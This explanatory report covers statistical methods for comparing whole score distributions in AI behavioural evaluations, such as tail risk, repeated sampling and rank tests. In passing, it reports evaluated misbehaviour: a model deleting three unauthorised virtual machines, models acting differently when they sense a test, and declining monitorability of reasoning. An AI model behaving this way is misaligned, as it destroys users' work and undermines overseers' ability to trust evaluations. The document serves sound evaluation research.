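# Comparing whole output distributions rather than averages in behavioural evaluations of AI models

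## What does a behavioural evaluation measure, and what is its distribution?

A behavioural evaluation samples an AI model's responses and scores how far they show a specified behaviour, such as toxicity, deception or compliance with harmful requests. Developers run these evaluations before releasing a model, and outside researchers run them to compare models or to find out whether a model treats some users worse than others. The published result is usually a single number, either the average score or the share of responses that counted as bad. That number summarises a set of scores, and two sets with the same average can have very different worst scores. Statisticians have many methods for comparing whole sets of scores, but using them takes some vocabulary and a clear idea of where the scores come from.

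### From prompt to score

*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source tool from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, that automates the whole process. A researcher writes a description of a behaviour, such as self-preservation. One language model studies the description and invents scenarios that might bring the behaviour out. Another acts out each scenario with the model under test, playing the user and simulating the results of any software tools. A judge, also a language model, then reads the transcript and scores how strongly the behaviour appeared, from 1 to 10. In other evaluations, the judge may be a simpler classifier or a person. A "response" can be anything from a one-line refusal to a long conversation, as long as it gets one score, and a higher score always means worse behaviour.

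In the audit behind Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, an investigator model held about 4,100 sessions with each model under study, working from about 2,100 scenario descriptions. A judge scored the transcripts on several dozen dimensions. Most transcripts have little to do with most dimensions. For example, a conversation about personal finance still gets a score for political propaganda. A low average on propaganda therefore partly reflects how few scenarios are likely to elicit it, and Anthropic regards the scores as useful mainly for comparing models. In any evaluation, the distribution of scores depends on both the model and the prompts.

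### Why one prompt has many possible scores

A language model writes its response one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the software around it draws one at random according to those probabilities. An early draw can determine the rest of the response. For example, a response that happens to open with an apology will probably go on to refuse.

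Kher, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, therefore describe a model as a random function of the prompt. For a prompt $x$, each possible response $y$ has some probability $p(y|x)$. Let the judge mark a response $b(y)=1$ if it shows the behaviour and $b(y)=0$ if it doesn't. The per-prompt rate is then

$$\theta = P(b(y)=1 \mid x),$$

the probability that this one prompt yields the behaviour when someone samples it again. On a scale from 1 to 10 each prompt has ten such probabilities, one for each score, and together they are the prompt's distribution.

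Evaluators cannot observe $\theta$ directly, so they estimate it from samples. An evaluator who samples a prompt 20 times and gets three harmful responses will estimate it at 15%. A single sample is nearly useless because, as Kher and colleagues point out, it cannot distinguish a rate of 60% from one of 99%. People who work with these models know from experience that one sample is not enough. Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 researchers for *Beyond One Output*, and one had recruited her husband and a graduate student to run prompts through ChatGPT by hand, hundreds of times, to look for rare behaviour.

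Setting a model's temperature to zero removes the random draw but does not make its responses fully repeatable. The temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the likeliest tokens, and at zero the software always takes the likeliest one. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), a study of how models handle harmful requests in encoded form, includes repeated runs with fixed prompts and no random draw. Only 12% to 58% of the responses were identical, and the verdict on whether the model had refused changed in 1.0% to 4.3% of cases. The hardware groups requests differently from run to run, which changes the order in which it adds numbers, and a tiny rounding difference can change one token and everything after it.

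Miller's more basic objection, in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), is that a lower temperature changes what is being measured. If a model's chance of giving the correct one-word answer ranges evenly from one third to certainty across a set of true-or-false questions, its average accuracy is two thirds. At temperature zero it always gives the likelier answer, so it gets every question right where its chance was above one half, and accuracy rises to three quarters. The effect is more serious for rare harms. If a prompt has a 10% chance of producing a harmful one-word answer, that answer disappears from a test at temperature zero, but users at an ordinary temperature still get it.

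### The two layers of variation

Scores in an evaluation vary for two reasons. Prompts differ in how readily they bring out the behaviour, and repeated answers to the same prompt differ by the luck of the draw. A standard identity, the law of total variance, splits the overall variation accordingly. The variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, and for a score $S$ on a randomly chosen prompt $x$

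$$\operatorname{Var}(S) = \operatorname{Var}_x(\operatorname{E}[S|x]) + \operatorname{E}_x(\operatorname{Var}[S|x]).$$

The term $\operatorname{Var}_x(\operatorname{E}[S|x])$ measures how much the prompts' own averages differ, and $\operatorname{E}_x(\operatorname{Var}[S|x])$ how much the answers to a typical prompt differ among themselves.

Suppose a response either shows a behaviour or doesn't, and that ten of 100 prompts produce it every time while the other 90 never do. The overall rate is 10% and the variance is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, all of it between prompts. If each of the 100 prompts instead produces the behaviour 10% of the time, the overall rate and variance are the same, but all the variance is within prompts. An evaluator who takes one answer per prompt will see about ten bad responses either way. In the first case, a developer can hope to find and fix the ten bad prompts. In the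 second, there are no particular prompts to fix, and a user who asks seven times has a better than even chance of seeing the behaviour.

Real evaluations fall between these extremes. Gupta and colleagues ran each of 50 scenarios five times and found that some consistently produced the behaviour and some consistently did not, while those with middling averages could produce it in one run and not in another. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful requests to four open models, 20 times each, and had a judge label every response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests got responses with different labels. One request for harmful instructions got three refusals, nine partial answers and eight full ones. Larsen varied the temperature as well as the random seed, so chance did not cause all of this variation.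 With the temperature fixed at 1.0, about 13% to 24% of requests still changed label across five seeds.

Those four models are small, and for larger ones the prompt can affect the answer far more than random sampling does. *DeflectBench* (2026), a benchmark of how readily models produce fallacious arguments, includes five answers from each model to each of 1,200 combinations of claim and prompt. GPT-5.5 refused all five times on 48.4% of the combinations, never on 44.1%, and sometimes on only 7.5%.

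The balance between within-question and between-question variation also depends on the task. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary of work at the US standards institute, includes two reasoning tests on which a group of models averaged about 83%. On word problems about small tables, the models were fairly consistent on each question but did much better on some questions than on others. On a test of logical fallacies, they were less consistent on each question, and their scores differed less between questions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared pairs of models on shared questions, including coding and mathematics tests, and found that variation within questions was typically larger than variation between them. *DeflectBench* suggests that this finding may not apply to refusals.

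An evaluator also has to decide which prompts the result is about. If only the listed prompts matter, as with a fixed set of known attacks, sampling repeatedly from each one is enough. More often the prompts represent a wider population of similar ones, so the choice of prompts adds further uncertainty. Wang gives the example of two models that answer 50 and 52 of the same 100 true-or-false questions correctly. Even if each model always gave the same answer to a given question, another 100 questions from the same source would typically shift a model's count by about five, so a lead of two is only weak evidence that one model is better.

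### Describing a set of scores

The researchers whom Reif and colleagues interviewed cared about the typical output, the spread, and the outliers that matter for safety. Each has a statistical counterpart. Take ten scores on a scale from 1 to 10:

1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 8.

The mean is the sum of the scores divided by their number, 30/10 = 3. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance and measures the spread in the same units as the scores. The squared distances from 3 add up to 44, so the variance is 44/10 = 4.4 and the standard deviation is about 2.1.

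The cumulative distribution gives, for each score, the share of responses at or below it. It is 0.7 at a score of 3, 0.9 at a score of 5, and reaches 1 at a score of 8. Anyone who has the whole curve can work out what share of responses got each score, which the mean and standard deviation alone don't allow.

A quantile is the score below which a given share of responses falls. We find it by reading the same curve in the other direction, from share to score. Many responses tie when scores are whole numbers, so the usual convention is to take the lowest score at which the cumulative distribution reaches that share. The 50% quantile, or median, of the ten scores is 2, and the 90% quantile is 5.

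A density suits scores that can take any value in a range, such as a toxicity classifier's output between 0 and 1. It is a curve whose area over an interval equals the share of responses in that interval, so a bump near 0.9 means a cluster of very toxic responses. For whole-number scores, a bar chart of the share of responses at each score shows the same information. The tail is the small share of responses with the worst scores, and in this set the worst tenth is the one response that scored 8.

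### Telling a difference from chance

Two sets of sampled scores will almost always differ somewhat, even if they come from the same model. Suppose an evaluator samples ten responses under each of two system prompts (the standing instructions that an operator gives a model) and finds five harmful ones, all under the same prompt. The null hypothesis is the assumption that the choice of system prompt makes no difference. If it is true, every arrangement of the five harmful responses among the 20 is equally likely, and about 3% of arrangements put all five under one prompt. That 3% is the p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. It is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true. By convention, many researchers count a p-value below 0.05 as evidence of a difference. Four harmful responses, all under one prompt, would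 give a p-value of about 0.09, which is above that threshold.

Power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size when it exists. Suppose one system prompt never produces harmful responses and another produces them half the time. If the evaluator needs at least five harmful responses out of ten from the second prompt to detect the difference, the power is 62%. If the second prompt produces harmful responses only one time in five, the power drops to about 3%. A finding of "no significant difference" from such a test would be almost no evidence that the two prompts have the same effect.

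Well-regarded benchmarks have the same weakness to a lesser degree. HumanEval, a coding test, has 164 problems. Wang calculates that two models near 50% accuracy must differ by about 11 percentage points to reach a p-value of 0.05, if the analyst takes one answer per problem and ignores that both models were tested on the same problems.

### Two models with the same average

This report uses one invented example to compare the methods. A judge scores 1,000 responses from each of two models for harm, where 1 means harmless and 10 means the most severe harm on the scale. Model A gets 910 scores of 1 and 90 scores of 2. Model B gets 990 scores of 1 and 10 scores of 10.

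| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| Standard deviation | 0.29 | 0.90 |
| Share of responses at or below 1 | 91% | 99% |
| Share of responses at or below 2 | 100% | 99% |
| 95% quantile | 2 | 1 |
| 99.5% quantile | 2 | 10 |

Both models have a mean of 1.09, which is (910 + 180)/1,000 for model A and (990 + 100)/1,000 for model B. Model B's standard deviation is about three times model A's, because squaring makes model B's ten responses at a distance of nearly 9 from the mean outweigh model A's 90 at a distance of nearly 1. Model A is worse at the 95% quantile, but model B is much worse at the 99.5% quantile.

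This case assumes that the 1,000 responses are independent, so knowing one score doesn't help predict another. Repeated answers to the same prompt usually violate this assumption. The case also assumes that the judge makes no mistakes, which isn't true of any real judge.

Models A and B could stand for three sorts of comparison, and each side of a comparison is called a "condition". In one sort, an experimenter sets the conditions. For example, Gupta and colleagues compared a model given a system prompt that induced an odd trait with the same model without the prompt. They did this for ten traits, with 50 conversations in each condition. The scores separated the two conditions for every trait except self-promotion, which the model showed just as often without the prompt.

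An evaluation may instead compare groups of users. In *HealMed* (2026), a multilingual medical benchmark, GPT-4o explicitly declined to answer 0.44% of the time across nine languages, but 1.50% in Swahili and 2.00% in Zulu. Each language had 400 responses, so Swahili and Zulu accounted for 14 of the 16 explicit refusals.

The comparison may also be between model versions. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes Anthropic's figures for how often a model internally treated a situation as a test and this influenced its behaviour. A judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10, and 43% of the transcripts from Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or higher, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. Each percentage gives only one point on that model's cumulative distribution, so we can't tell from them whether the extra transcripts scored 6 or 10.

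## When does an average hide rare harmful behaviour?

Model B's ten worst responses each score nine points above harmless, and model A's 90 mildly bad responses each score one point above it. Both models therefore total 90 points above harmless over 1,000 responses, which gives them the same mean. Whether an evaluator can safely treat the two models as equal depends on what the scores mean and on who receives the bad responses.

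### Severe failures offset by mild improvements

The same cancellation can happen when a developer updates a model. Suppose an update makes a share $\varepsilon$ of responses worse by $D$ points and all the others better by $d$ points. The mean stays where it was if

$$\varepsilon D = (1-\varepsilon)d.$$

If 1% of responses get worse by nine points, an improvement of about 0.09 points in the other 99% is enough to leave the average unchanged. A slightly politer tone might produce that improvement if the judge gives polite responses lower harm scores.

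This matters most when harm grows faster than the score. If harm grows with the square of the score's distance from 1, model A's 90 mildly bad responses do 90 × 1 = 90 units of harm, while model B's ten severe ones do 10 × 81 = 810, nine times as much.

Real severity scales often have unequal steps. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models' diagnoses with those doctors had recorded on the wards of a large public hospital in Johannesburg. A jury of three language models scored each diagnosis for patient safety from 1 to 5, with higher scores being safer (the reverse of the scale for models A and B). A score of 2 means major harm such as organ damage is probable, and a 1 means the wrong treatment could kill the patient or cause severe permanent damage. An average counts a drop from 2 to 1 the same as a drop from 5 to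 4.

One remedy is to report each level of severity separately. In its 2026 system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI describes replaying parts of its staff's coding sessions with both the new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and its predecessor, GPT-5.5. A monitor graded any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Most of it was mild, such as overstating confidence. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. GPT-5.6 Sol took level 3 actions more often than GPT-5.5, though still rarely. In one real session, a user had authorised the model to delete three virtual machines. It couldn't find them, so it ran the cleanup on three others and may have destroyed unsaved work. A few cases like this would barely change an average over all sessions, which would mostly reflect the many overconfident answers.

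### Failures in one part of the test

An overall mean weights each group's mean by the group's size, so a small group gets a small weight. If 2% of users get harmful responses 10% of the time and everyone else gets them 0.1% of the time, the overall rate is about 0.3%. That is three times the rate for most users and about a thirtieth of the rate for the small group.

An average across topics can hide a high rate of harmful behaviour in one of them. Contreras (2026), in *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models*, tested 20 commercial models with a tool from Contreras's own company, using 25 prompts in each of ten areas. On average, the models responded safely to 95.7% of the prompts about misinformation but only 24.3% of those about privacy and impersonation. The models' overall scores ranged from 52.4% to 86.2%, and a reader could not tell from any of them that one area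 was so much worse than another. The overall scores also depend on giving every area the same number of prompts. A test with more privacy prompts would have given the same models lower scores on average.

Changes in different parts of an evaluation can also cancel out. OpenAI measures how well a monitor can infer a model's behaviour from its written reasoning. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 had about the same average score across all the tests, but GPT-5.6 Sol was easier to monitor on tests of misbehaving agents and on medical questions where the patient had suggested a diagnosis, and harder to monitor on impossible tasks and moral questions. Even when the average moves, it can hide a change in the opposite direction. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the August and October versions of GPT-5 on difficult prompts. Scores improved in most categories, but the score for extremism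 fell from 0.933 to 0.925.

A drop that small may be due to chance, and breaking results into parts makes chance a bigger problem because each part has less data. GPT-5.6 Sol appeared to get worse on one of the monitoring tests, which looks for false promises to keep working in the background. Each of its results on that test was based on only two to five cases of the behaviour, and OpenAI calls the apparent decline highly uncertain.

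### Changing only the user's name

In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) tested whether OpenAI's models treat some groups of users worse than others. They took the opening messages of real ChatGPT conversations and generated new responses to each one, changing only the user's name given to the model to suggest a different gender or race. GPT-4o rated the responses on nine criteria, including accuracy and clarity. For GPT-4o-mini, the model they studied most closely, average quality did not differ significantly between women's and men's names, or between names typical of four racial groups.

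They then measured harmful stereotypes. The judge read two responses to the same message without knowing which one was written for a user with a woman's name. It decided whether giving one to a woman and the other to a man would amount to a harmful stereotype and, if so, which way round. The measure is the share of pairs that fit the stereotype minus the share that fit it in reverse. The subtraction removes the effect of random sampling. For example, an ambiguous request for "ECE" projects can produce ideas about either education or engineering. If both groups get each kind half the time, then in 25% of pairs the woman gets education and the man engineering, and in another 25% the reverse happens. The difference is zero, as it should be when the name has no effect.

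Across random English chats, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1%. On requests to write a story, however, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate was above 2%, while every other model stayed below 1% on all 66 tasks. An evaluator who checked only average quality would have missed the stereotypes, and the average rate over random chats would have made them look negligible because most chats are not requests for stories.

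The subtraction could itself hide stereotyping, because if a model stereotyped women on some prompts and did the reverse on others, the two would cancel in the average. Little cancelled for GPT-4o-mini, whose reverse rate was only about a tenth of its forward rate across tasks. The judge's ratings agreed well with people's for gender (a correlation of 0.86) but less well for race (0.34 to 0.75), so the findings on race are less certain.

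OpenAI still runs a version of this audit. For GPT-5.6 it used more than 600 prompts, chosen to be about ten times as likely to reveal bias as ordinary traffic, and divided the result by ten to estimate the rate for an average user. That estimate is a poor guide to the rate for someone who mostly asks for stories.

Audits that don't account for random variation are hard to interpret. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites tests of emergency triage in which swapping the patient's gender changed between 9.9% and 43.8% of answers across five models. It points out that researchers rarely compare such figures with the share of answers that change when the prompt stays the same. When Larsen repeated harmful requests with new random seeds, some labels changed. Triage is a different task, but those changes suggest that a figure near 10% could be mostly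 noise.

Some audits find no significant difference between groups. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent five models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, changing only the applicant's name, not the user's. After correction for multiple comparisons, none of their 36 planned contrasts was significant. Being listed first helped a candidate as much as any demographic effect they measured.

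### Yes/no scores and the effect of scale

Many evaluations record only whether a response showed the behaviour. If a response that did scores 1 and any other scores 0, the mean is the failure rate $p$. This rate determines the whole distribution of scores, because a share $p$ of them are 1 and the rest are 0. Two models with the same failure rate therefore have identical score distributions, and no comparison of their pooled scores can tell them apart. They can still fail at different rates on individual prompts.

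To see why this matters, we need to know how small rates add up over many responses. If each response independently has a probability $p$ of being harmful, all $n$ responses are harmless with probability $(1-p)^n$. The chance of at least one harmful response is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

| Failure rate $p$ | 100 responses | 10,000 responses | 1,000,000 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
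| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 63% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 1% | 63% |

If model B's true rate of maximally harmful responses is 1%, someone who reads 100 of its responses has a 63% chance of seeing at least one harmful one. This probability is different from the expected number of harmful responses, which is $np$ for $n$ responses at a rate of $p$. A million responses at a rate of one in a million include one harmful response on average, but 37% of the time they include none, and sometimes two or three. At the same rate, a service that gives a billion responses a day would produce about 1,000 harmful ones.

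A company counting incidents among many users who choose their prompts independently needs only the mean, because $p$ is then the overall failure rate, however much the rates for individual prompts vary. For one person who sends the same prompt repeatedly, $p$ is that prompt's own failure rate, and the mean can be badly misleading. Suppose the overall rate is 1%. If every prompt has a 1% failure rate, about 63% of prompts will have produced at least one failure after 100 attempts each. If one prompt in 100 always fails and the rest never do, only 1% will have produced a failure, no matter how many attempts are made.

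Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, found a pattern between these extremes. They gave 5,694 safety prompts to Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, five times each, and then 150 times each in a separate run. The overall rate of unsafe responses was almost the same in both runs (7.50% and 7.54%), but the number of prompts that failed at least once doubled, from 771 to 1,554. If every prompt had failed at the same 7.5% rate, about 1,850 would have failed at least once in five attempts, and practically all of them in 150. Instead, 73% never failed in 150 attempts, so the failures came from a minority of prompts, many of which had passed the five-sample test. A second model, Gemma 3n E4B, had an overall rate of 0.63% in both runs, but the number of prompts that failed at least once rose from 84 to 290.

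Of the prompts that Qwen had passed five times out of five, 16.0% failed in the longer run. Some of these failures were predictable. Broadwater and Broadwater trained a classifier on the wording and meaning of the prompts, using only the five-sample results. Of the 10% of prompts it ranked riskiest, 40.8% failed. Some of the failures may be the judge's mistakes, since it agreed with a human rater on only 80% of 200 responses.

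Taking few samples per prompt underestimates how many prompts can fail, but in principle it does not underestimate the overall failure rate. A single response to a prompt gives an estimate of either 0 or 1, as *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) notes, but over many prompts these estimates average out to the right rate. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, Broadwater (2026) ran each prompt 100 times at each of several temperatures and found failure rates of 5.5% at temperature 0, 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1.0. Broadwater concluded that testing with few samples substantially underestimates risk, which is wrong in principle if risk means the overall failure rate.

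### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Language models answer billions of queries a day, so even a very low rate of harmful answers per prompt matters. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) looked for such rates using 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a standard safety benchmark. The requests, such as how to write an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details, used no special wording to get around a model's safeguards. Five open models each answered every request once at temperature zero (the "greedy" answer), then 10,000 times at temperature 1.0. A judge scored each answer from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.75 or more counted as harmful.

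| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With repeated sampling, Llama-3.1-8B eventually gave a harmful answer to 74.0% of the 313 requests. It looks quite safe by the usual test because its greedy answer was harmful for only about five requests, the same number as for Qwen2.5-7B. Angell and colleagues report that Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B up to about 1,000 samples per request, and to more of them after that.

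The 74.0% is the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples, not the share of answers that were harmful. If each of those requests had produced exactly one harmful answer, the overall failure rate would be only 0.0074%. The share of requests with a harmful answer can only rise as the number of samples grows, and it approaches 100% if every request has some chance, however small, of producing one. Part of the jump may also come from the change of temperature. Judge errors can inflate the figure too, since a judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would mark about 63% of requests as having a harmful answer even if every answer were harmless. The result still matters because a determined user can ask many times, but the percentages mean little without the number of samples.

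Comparing models at the same number of samples is fairer, but which model looks safer can still depend on that number. For example, a model X might have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing per sample on 80% of requests and never fail on the rest, while a model Y has a 1 in 10 chance on 20% of requests and never fails on the rest. With ten samples per request, about 0.8% of model X's requests and 13% of model Y's will get at least one harmful answer. With 10,000 samples, the figures are 80% and 20%. Yet model Y's overall failure rate is 2%, 25 times model X's 0.08%. Model X is worse if the concern is that a persistent person will eventually get a harmful answer to almost any request, and model Y is worse if the concern is the total number of harmful answers. Knowing the failure rate for each request would let an evaluator assess both, and Angell and colleagues develop a more efficient way of estimating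 these rates.

### When the mean is enough

A mean is a good summary when the whole distribution shifts together. If every score rises by half a point, so do the median and the 99% quantile, and the mean measures the shift using all the data. Exact shifts are impossible on a scale with a fixed top and bottom, but a broad improvement often both lowers the average and shrinks the tail.

In the hospital comparison, Bassett and colleagues worried that a model with a high average might still make more dangerous mistakes than the doctors, so they also counted the cases in which the jury's average score fell below 2, which they treated as severe risks. (This is the patient-safety score according to the paper's text, but a composite that also includes diagnostic accuracy according to its table.) The models' average safety scores ranged from 2.98 to 3.50 out of 5, against 2.54 for the ward diagnoses.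 The models' severe-risk rates ranged from 10% to 18%, while the ward diagnoses had a rate of 20% on 139 largely random cases and 23% on 161 cases chosen because the models and the ward disagreed. The six models with the highest average safety scores also had the six lowest severe-risk rates. An evaluator who looked only at the averages here would have ranked the models much the same way, but would not have learned that even the best of them posed a severe risk in 10% of cases.

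That rate is open to doubt. The jury was about one point stricter than the human experts on average. After Bassett and colleagues adjusted its scores to match the experts' and set a new, effectively stricter threshold, every severe-risk rate fell below 3%. The reference diagnoses were sometimes doubtful too. When senior specialists reviewed 20 cases where the models and the expert panels disagreed most, nine of the ten models scored higher than the panels, so some of the "dangerous" diagnoses may have been right.

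The mean also suffices when harm increases linearly with the score. If a response with score $s$ does $k(s-1)$ units of harm, then $n$ responses with mean score $\bar{s}$ do $nk(\bar{s}-1)$ units, however the scores are distributed. This assumption is reasonable if, for example, the score measures how many minutes of a user's time a bad answer wastes. Under this assumption, models A and B are equally harmful.

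Finally, researchers can usually estimate a mean more precisely than a tail, because every response contributes to the mean but only a few contribute to the tail. With 300 cases, Bassett and colleagues could estimate a model's average score to within about 3%. But GPT-5.1's severe-risk rate came from 29 of 288 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from 7% to 14%.

The advantage is smaller when the behaviour is rare. Model B's mean of 1.09 has a standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) of $0.90/\sqrt{1000}$, or about 0.03. This is less than 3% of the mean, but nearly a third of the 0.09 that reflects harm, since the lowest possible score is 1. The 1% rate of maximally harmful responses has a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points, also nearly a third of its value, because both estimates depend on the same ten responses.

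## What do rank tests and tests on cumulative distributions detect?

A comparison of means cannot separate models A and B, because both average 1.09. A two-sample test checks more broadly whether two sets of scores come from the same distribution. The classical versions either rank the scores or compare their cumulative distributions, without assuming that the scores follow a bell curve. These tests find a clear difference between models A and B, but almost all of it lies in the mild scores. The best-known test even indicates that model B tends to score lower, even though it is the only one that produces severe harm.

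### The Mann–Whitney test

The Mann–Whitney test, or Wilcoxon rank-sum test, uses only the order of the scores. *Revisiting the Brunner-Munzel test from the viewpoint of local linear approximation* (Oku, 2026) gives an example with two sets of five scores: 1, 3, 4, 4, 7 and 3, 4, 6, 8, 9. We pool the ten scores and rank them from lowest to highest. Tied scores each get the average of the places they occupy, so the two 3s, in second and third place, each get a rank of 2.5, and the three 4s each get 5. The ranks of the second set are then 2.5, 5, 7, 9 and 10, which add up to 33.5. If we ranked those five scores only among themselves, their ranks would add up to 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15. The difference, 18.5, is the test statistic $U$.

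$U$ is a count of pairs. There are 25 ways to pair a score from one set with a score from the other. The second set's score is higher in 17 of them and tied in three, and 17 + 3/2 = 18.5. Dividing by 25 gives 0.74, which estimates

$$\theta = P(Y > X) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(Y = X),$$

the probability that a random score $Y$ from the second condition is higher than a random score $X$ from the first, with a tie counting as half. A value of 1/2 means that each side is equally likely to have the higher score.

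To get a p-value, we assume that both conditions have the same distribution, so that every way of dealing out the ranks is equally likely. With $n$ and $m$ responses, $U$ then averages $nm/2$, and its variance is

$$\frac{nm}{12}\left[(N+1) - \sum_j \frac{t_j^3 - t_j}{N(N-1)}\right],$$

where $N = n + m$ and $t_j$ is the number of responses that share the $j$-th distinct score. The sum corrects for ties. The distance of $U$ from its average, in standard deviations, is called $z$, and a $z$ beyond about 2 in either direction gives a p-value below 0.05.

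For models A and B, the pooled scores are 1,900 ones (rank 950.5 each), 90 twos (1,945.5) and ten tens (1,995.5). Model B's ranks add up to 960,950. Subtracting 500,500, the sum of the ranks from 1 to 1,000, leaves $U$ = 460,450 out of a million pairs, so $\theta$ is about 0.460. Counting the pairs directly gives the same result, with model B scoring higher in 1.0% of them, model A scoring higher in 8.9%, and ties in the other 90.1%. The standard deviation of $U$ is 4,875, which gives $z = -8.1$. Without the tie correction, the standard deviation would be 12,913 and $z$ would be only −3.1.

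The test therefore gives very strong evidence that model B scores lower. This is correct in the sense that model A's response is worse about nine times as often as model B's. But the ranks don't depend on how much worse a response is. If model B's ten worst responses had scored 3 instead of 10, every rank would be the same, and so would the result. Model B would have to produce 83 tens in 1,000 responses before $\theta$ reached 1/2, and its mean would then be 1.75.

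### Common misreadings

The Mann–Whitney test responds to both the location and the shape of the distributions, as *Some Statistical and Data Challenges When Building Early-Stage Digital Experimentation* (2024) points out. Many people believe that it compares medians. The textbook *Foundations of Descriptive and Inferential Statistics* (2013), for example, introduces it as a test "for a population median". But the test gives a $z$ of −8.1 for models A and B, which both have a median of 1. Medians can also differ when $\theta$ is 1/2, as they do for two distributions that Oku describes. One is a bell curve centred on 0. The other is a mixture of two narrower bell curves, with 70% of its values around −1 and 30% around 2.9, and its median is about −0.4. A difference in $\theta$ implies a difference in medians only when one distribution is a shifted copy of the other.

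The test also misses some kinds of difference. Suppose one model scores 3 every time, while another scores 1 half the time and 10 the other half. Each model has the higher score in half of the pairs, so the estimate of $\theta$ approaches 1/2 as an evaluator collects more responses.

When rank tests compare more than two models, the results can be circular. Oku's example has three sets of scores, {1, 6, 8}, {2, 4, 9} and {3, 5, 7}. The second beats the first in five of nine pairs, the third beats the second in five of nine, and the first beats the third in five of nine. Pairwise rank tests may therefore give no consistent ranking of models.

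Rare severe responses are hard to detect when the ordinary scores vary a lot. *Detecting Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures in a Two-Sample Problem* (2020) proves that the Wilcoxon test loses all power in large samples if the share of unusual observations shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$. If two models scored by a toxicity classifier with no tied outputs differ only in that one gives an extreme response 1% of the time, $\theta$ rises by at most 0.005. With 1,000 responses from each model, the typical random error in $\theta$ is 0.013, so the test would detect the difference only about 7% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take roughly 52,000 responses from each model.

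### Unequal spreads and the Brunner–Munzel test

The standard Mann–Whitney p-value assumes that the two distributions are identical, which is stricter than assuming $\theta = 1/2$. If one condition's scores are much more spread out, the variance formula is wrong. *The nonparametric Behrens-Fisher problem in small samples* (2022) finds that the test performs poorly in this case, particularly when the sample sizes also differ.

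This error can be large. Suppose 1,000 scores from one model cluster tightly, and each of 100 scores from another is equally likely to fall above or below the cluster. The true $\theta$ is 1/2, but a test at the 5% level will give a significant result about a quarter of the time, because the estimate depends almost entirely on how many of the 100 scattered scores happen to fall above the cluster. With 100 clustered scores and 1,000 scattered ones, the same test would almost never give a significant result.

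The Brunner–Munzel test estimates the variance from the data instead. For each response from model A, we count how many of model B's scores are lower, with ties counting half, and do the same for each response from model B. If $s_A^2$ and $s_B^2$ are the variances of these two sets of counts, the statistic is

$$W = \frac{\hat\theta - 1/2}{s}, \qquad s^2 = \frac{s_A^2}{nm^2} + \frac{s_B^2}{n^2m},$$

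where $\hat\theta$ is the estimate of $\theta$, and $n$ and $m$ are the numbers of responses from models A and B. For our two models, $s$ is 0.0048 and $W$ is −8.2, with a 95% confidence interval for $\theta$ from 0.451 to 0.470. The conclusion is the same as before because the test still asks only which side tends to score higher.

*The robusTest package* (2022) offers a similar correction. Oku recommends considering a permutation version of Brunner–Munzel when either group has fewer than about ten observations, because the ordinary version tends to give too many false positives. The ordinary version also becomes inaccurate at very strict significance levels such as 0.005. The newer, related $C^2$ test stays accurate at those levels but needs at least 15 observations per group.

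### Tests on cumulative distributions

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the two cumulative distributions directly. Its statistic is the largest vertical gap between them:

$$D = \max_s |F_A(s) - F_B(s)|,$$

where $F_A(s)$ is the share of model A's responses that score $s$ or less. In large samples, a gap is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds about $1.36\sqrt{(n+m)/(nm)}$, which is 0.061 for 1,000 responses per model.

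| Score | Model A, share at or below | Model B, share at or below | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.08 |
| 2 to 9 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

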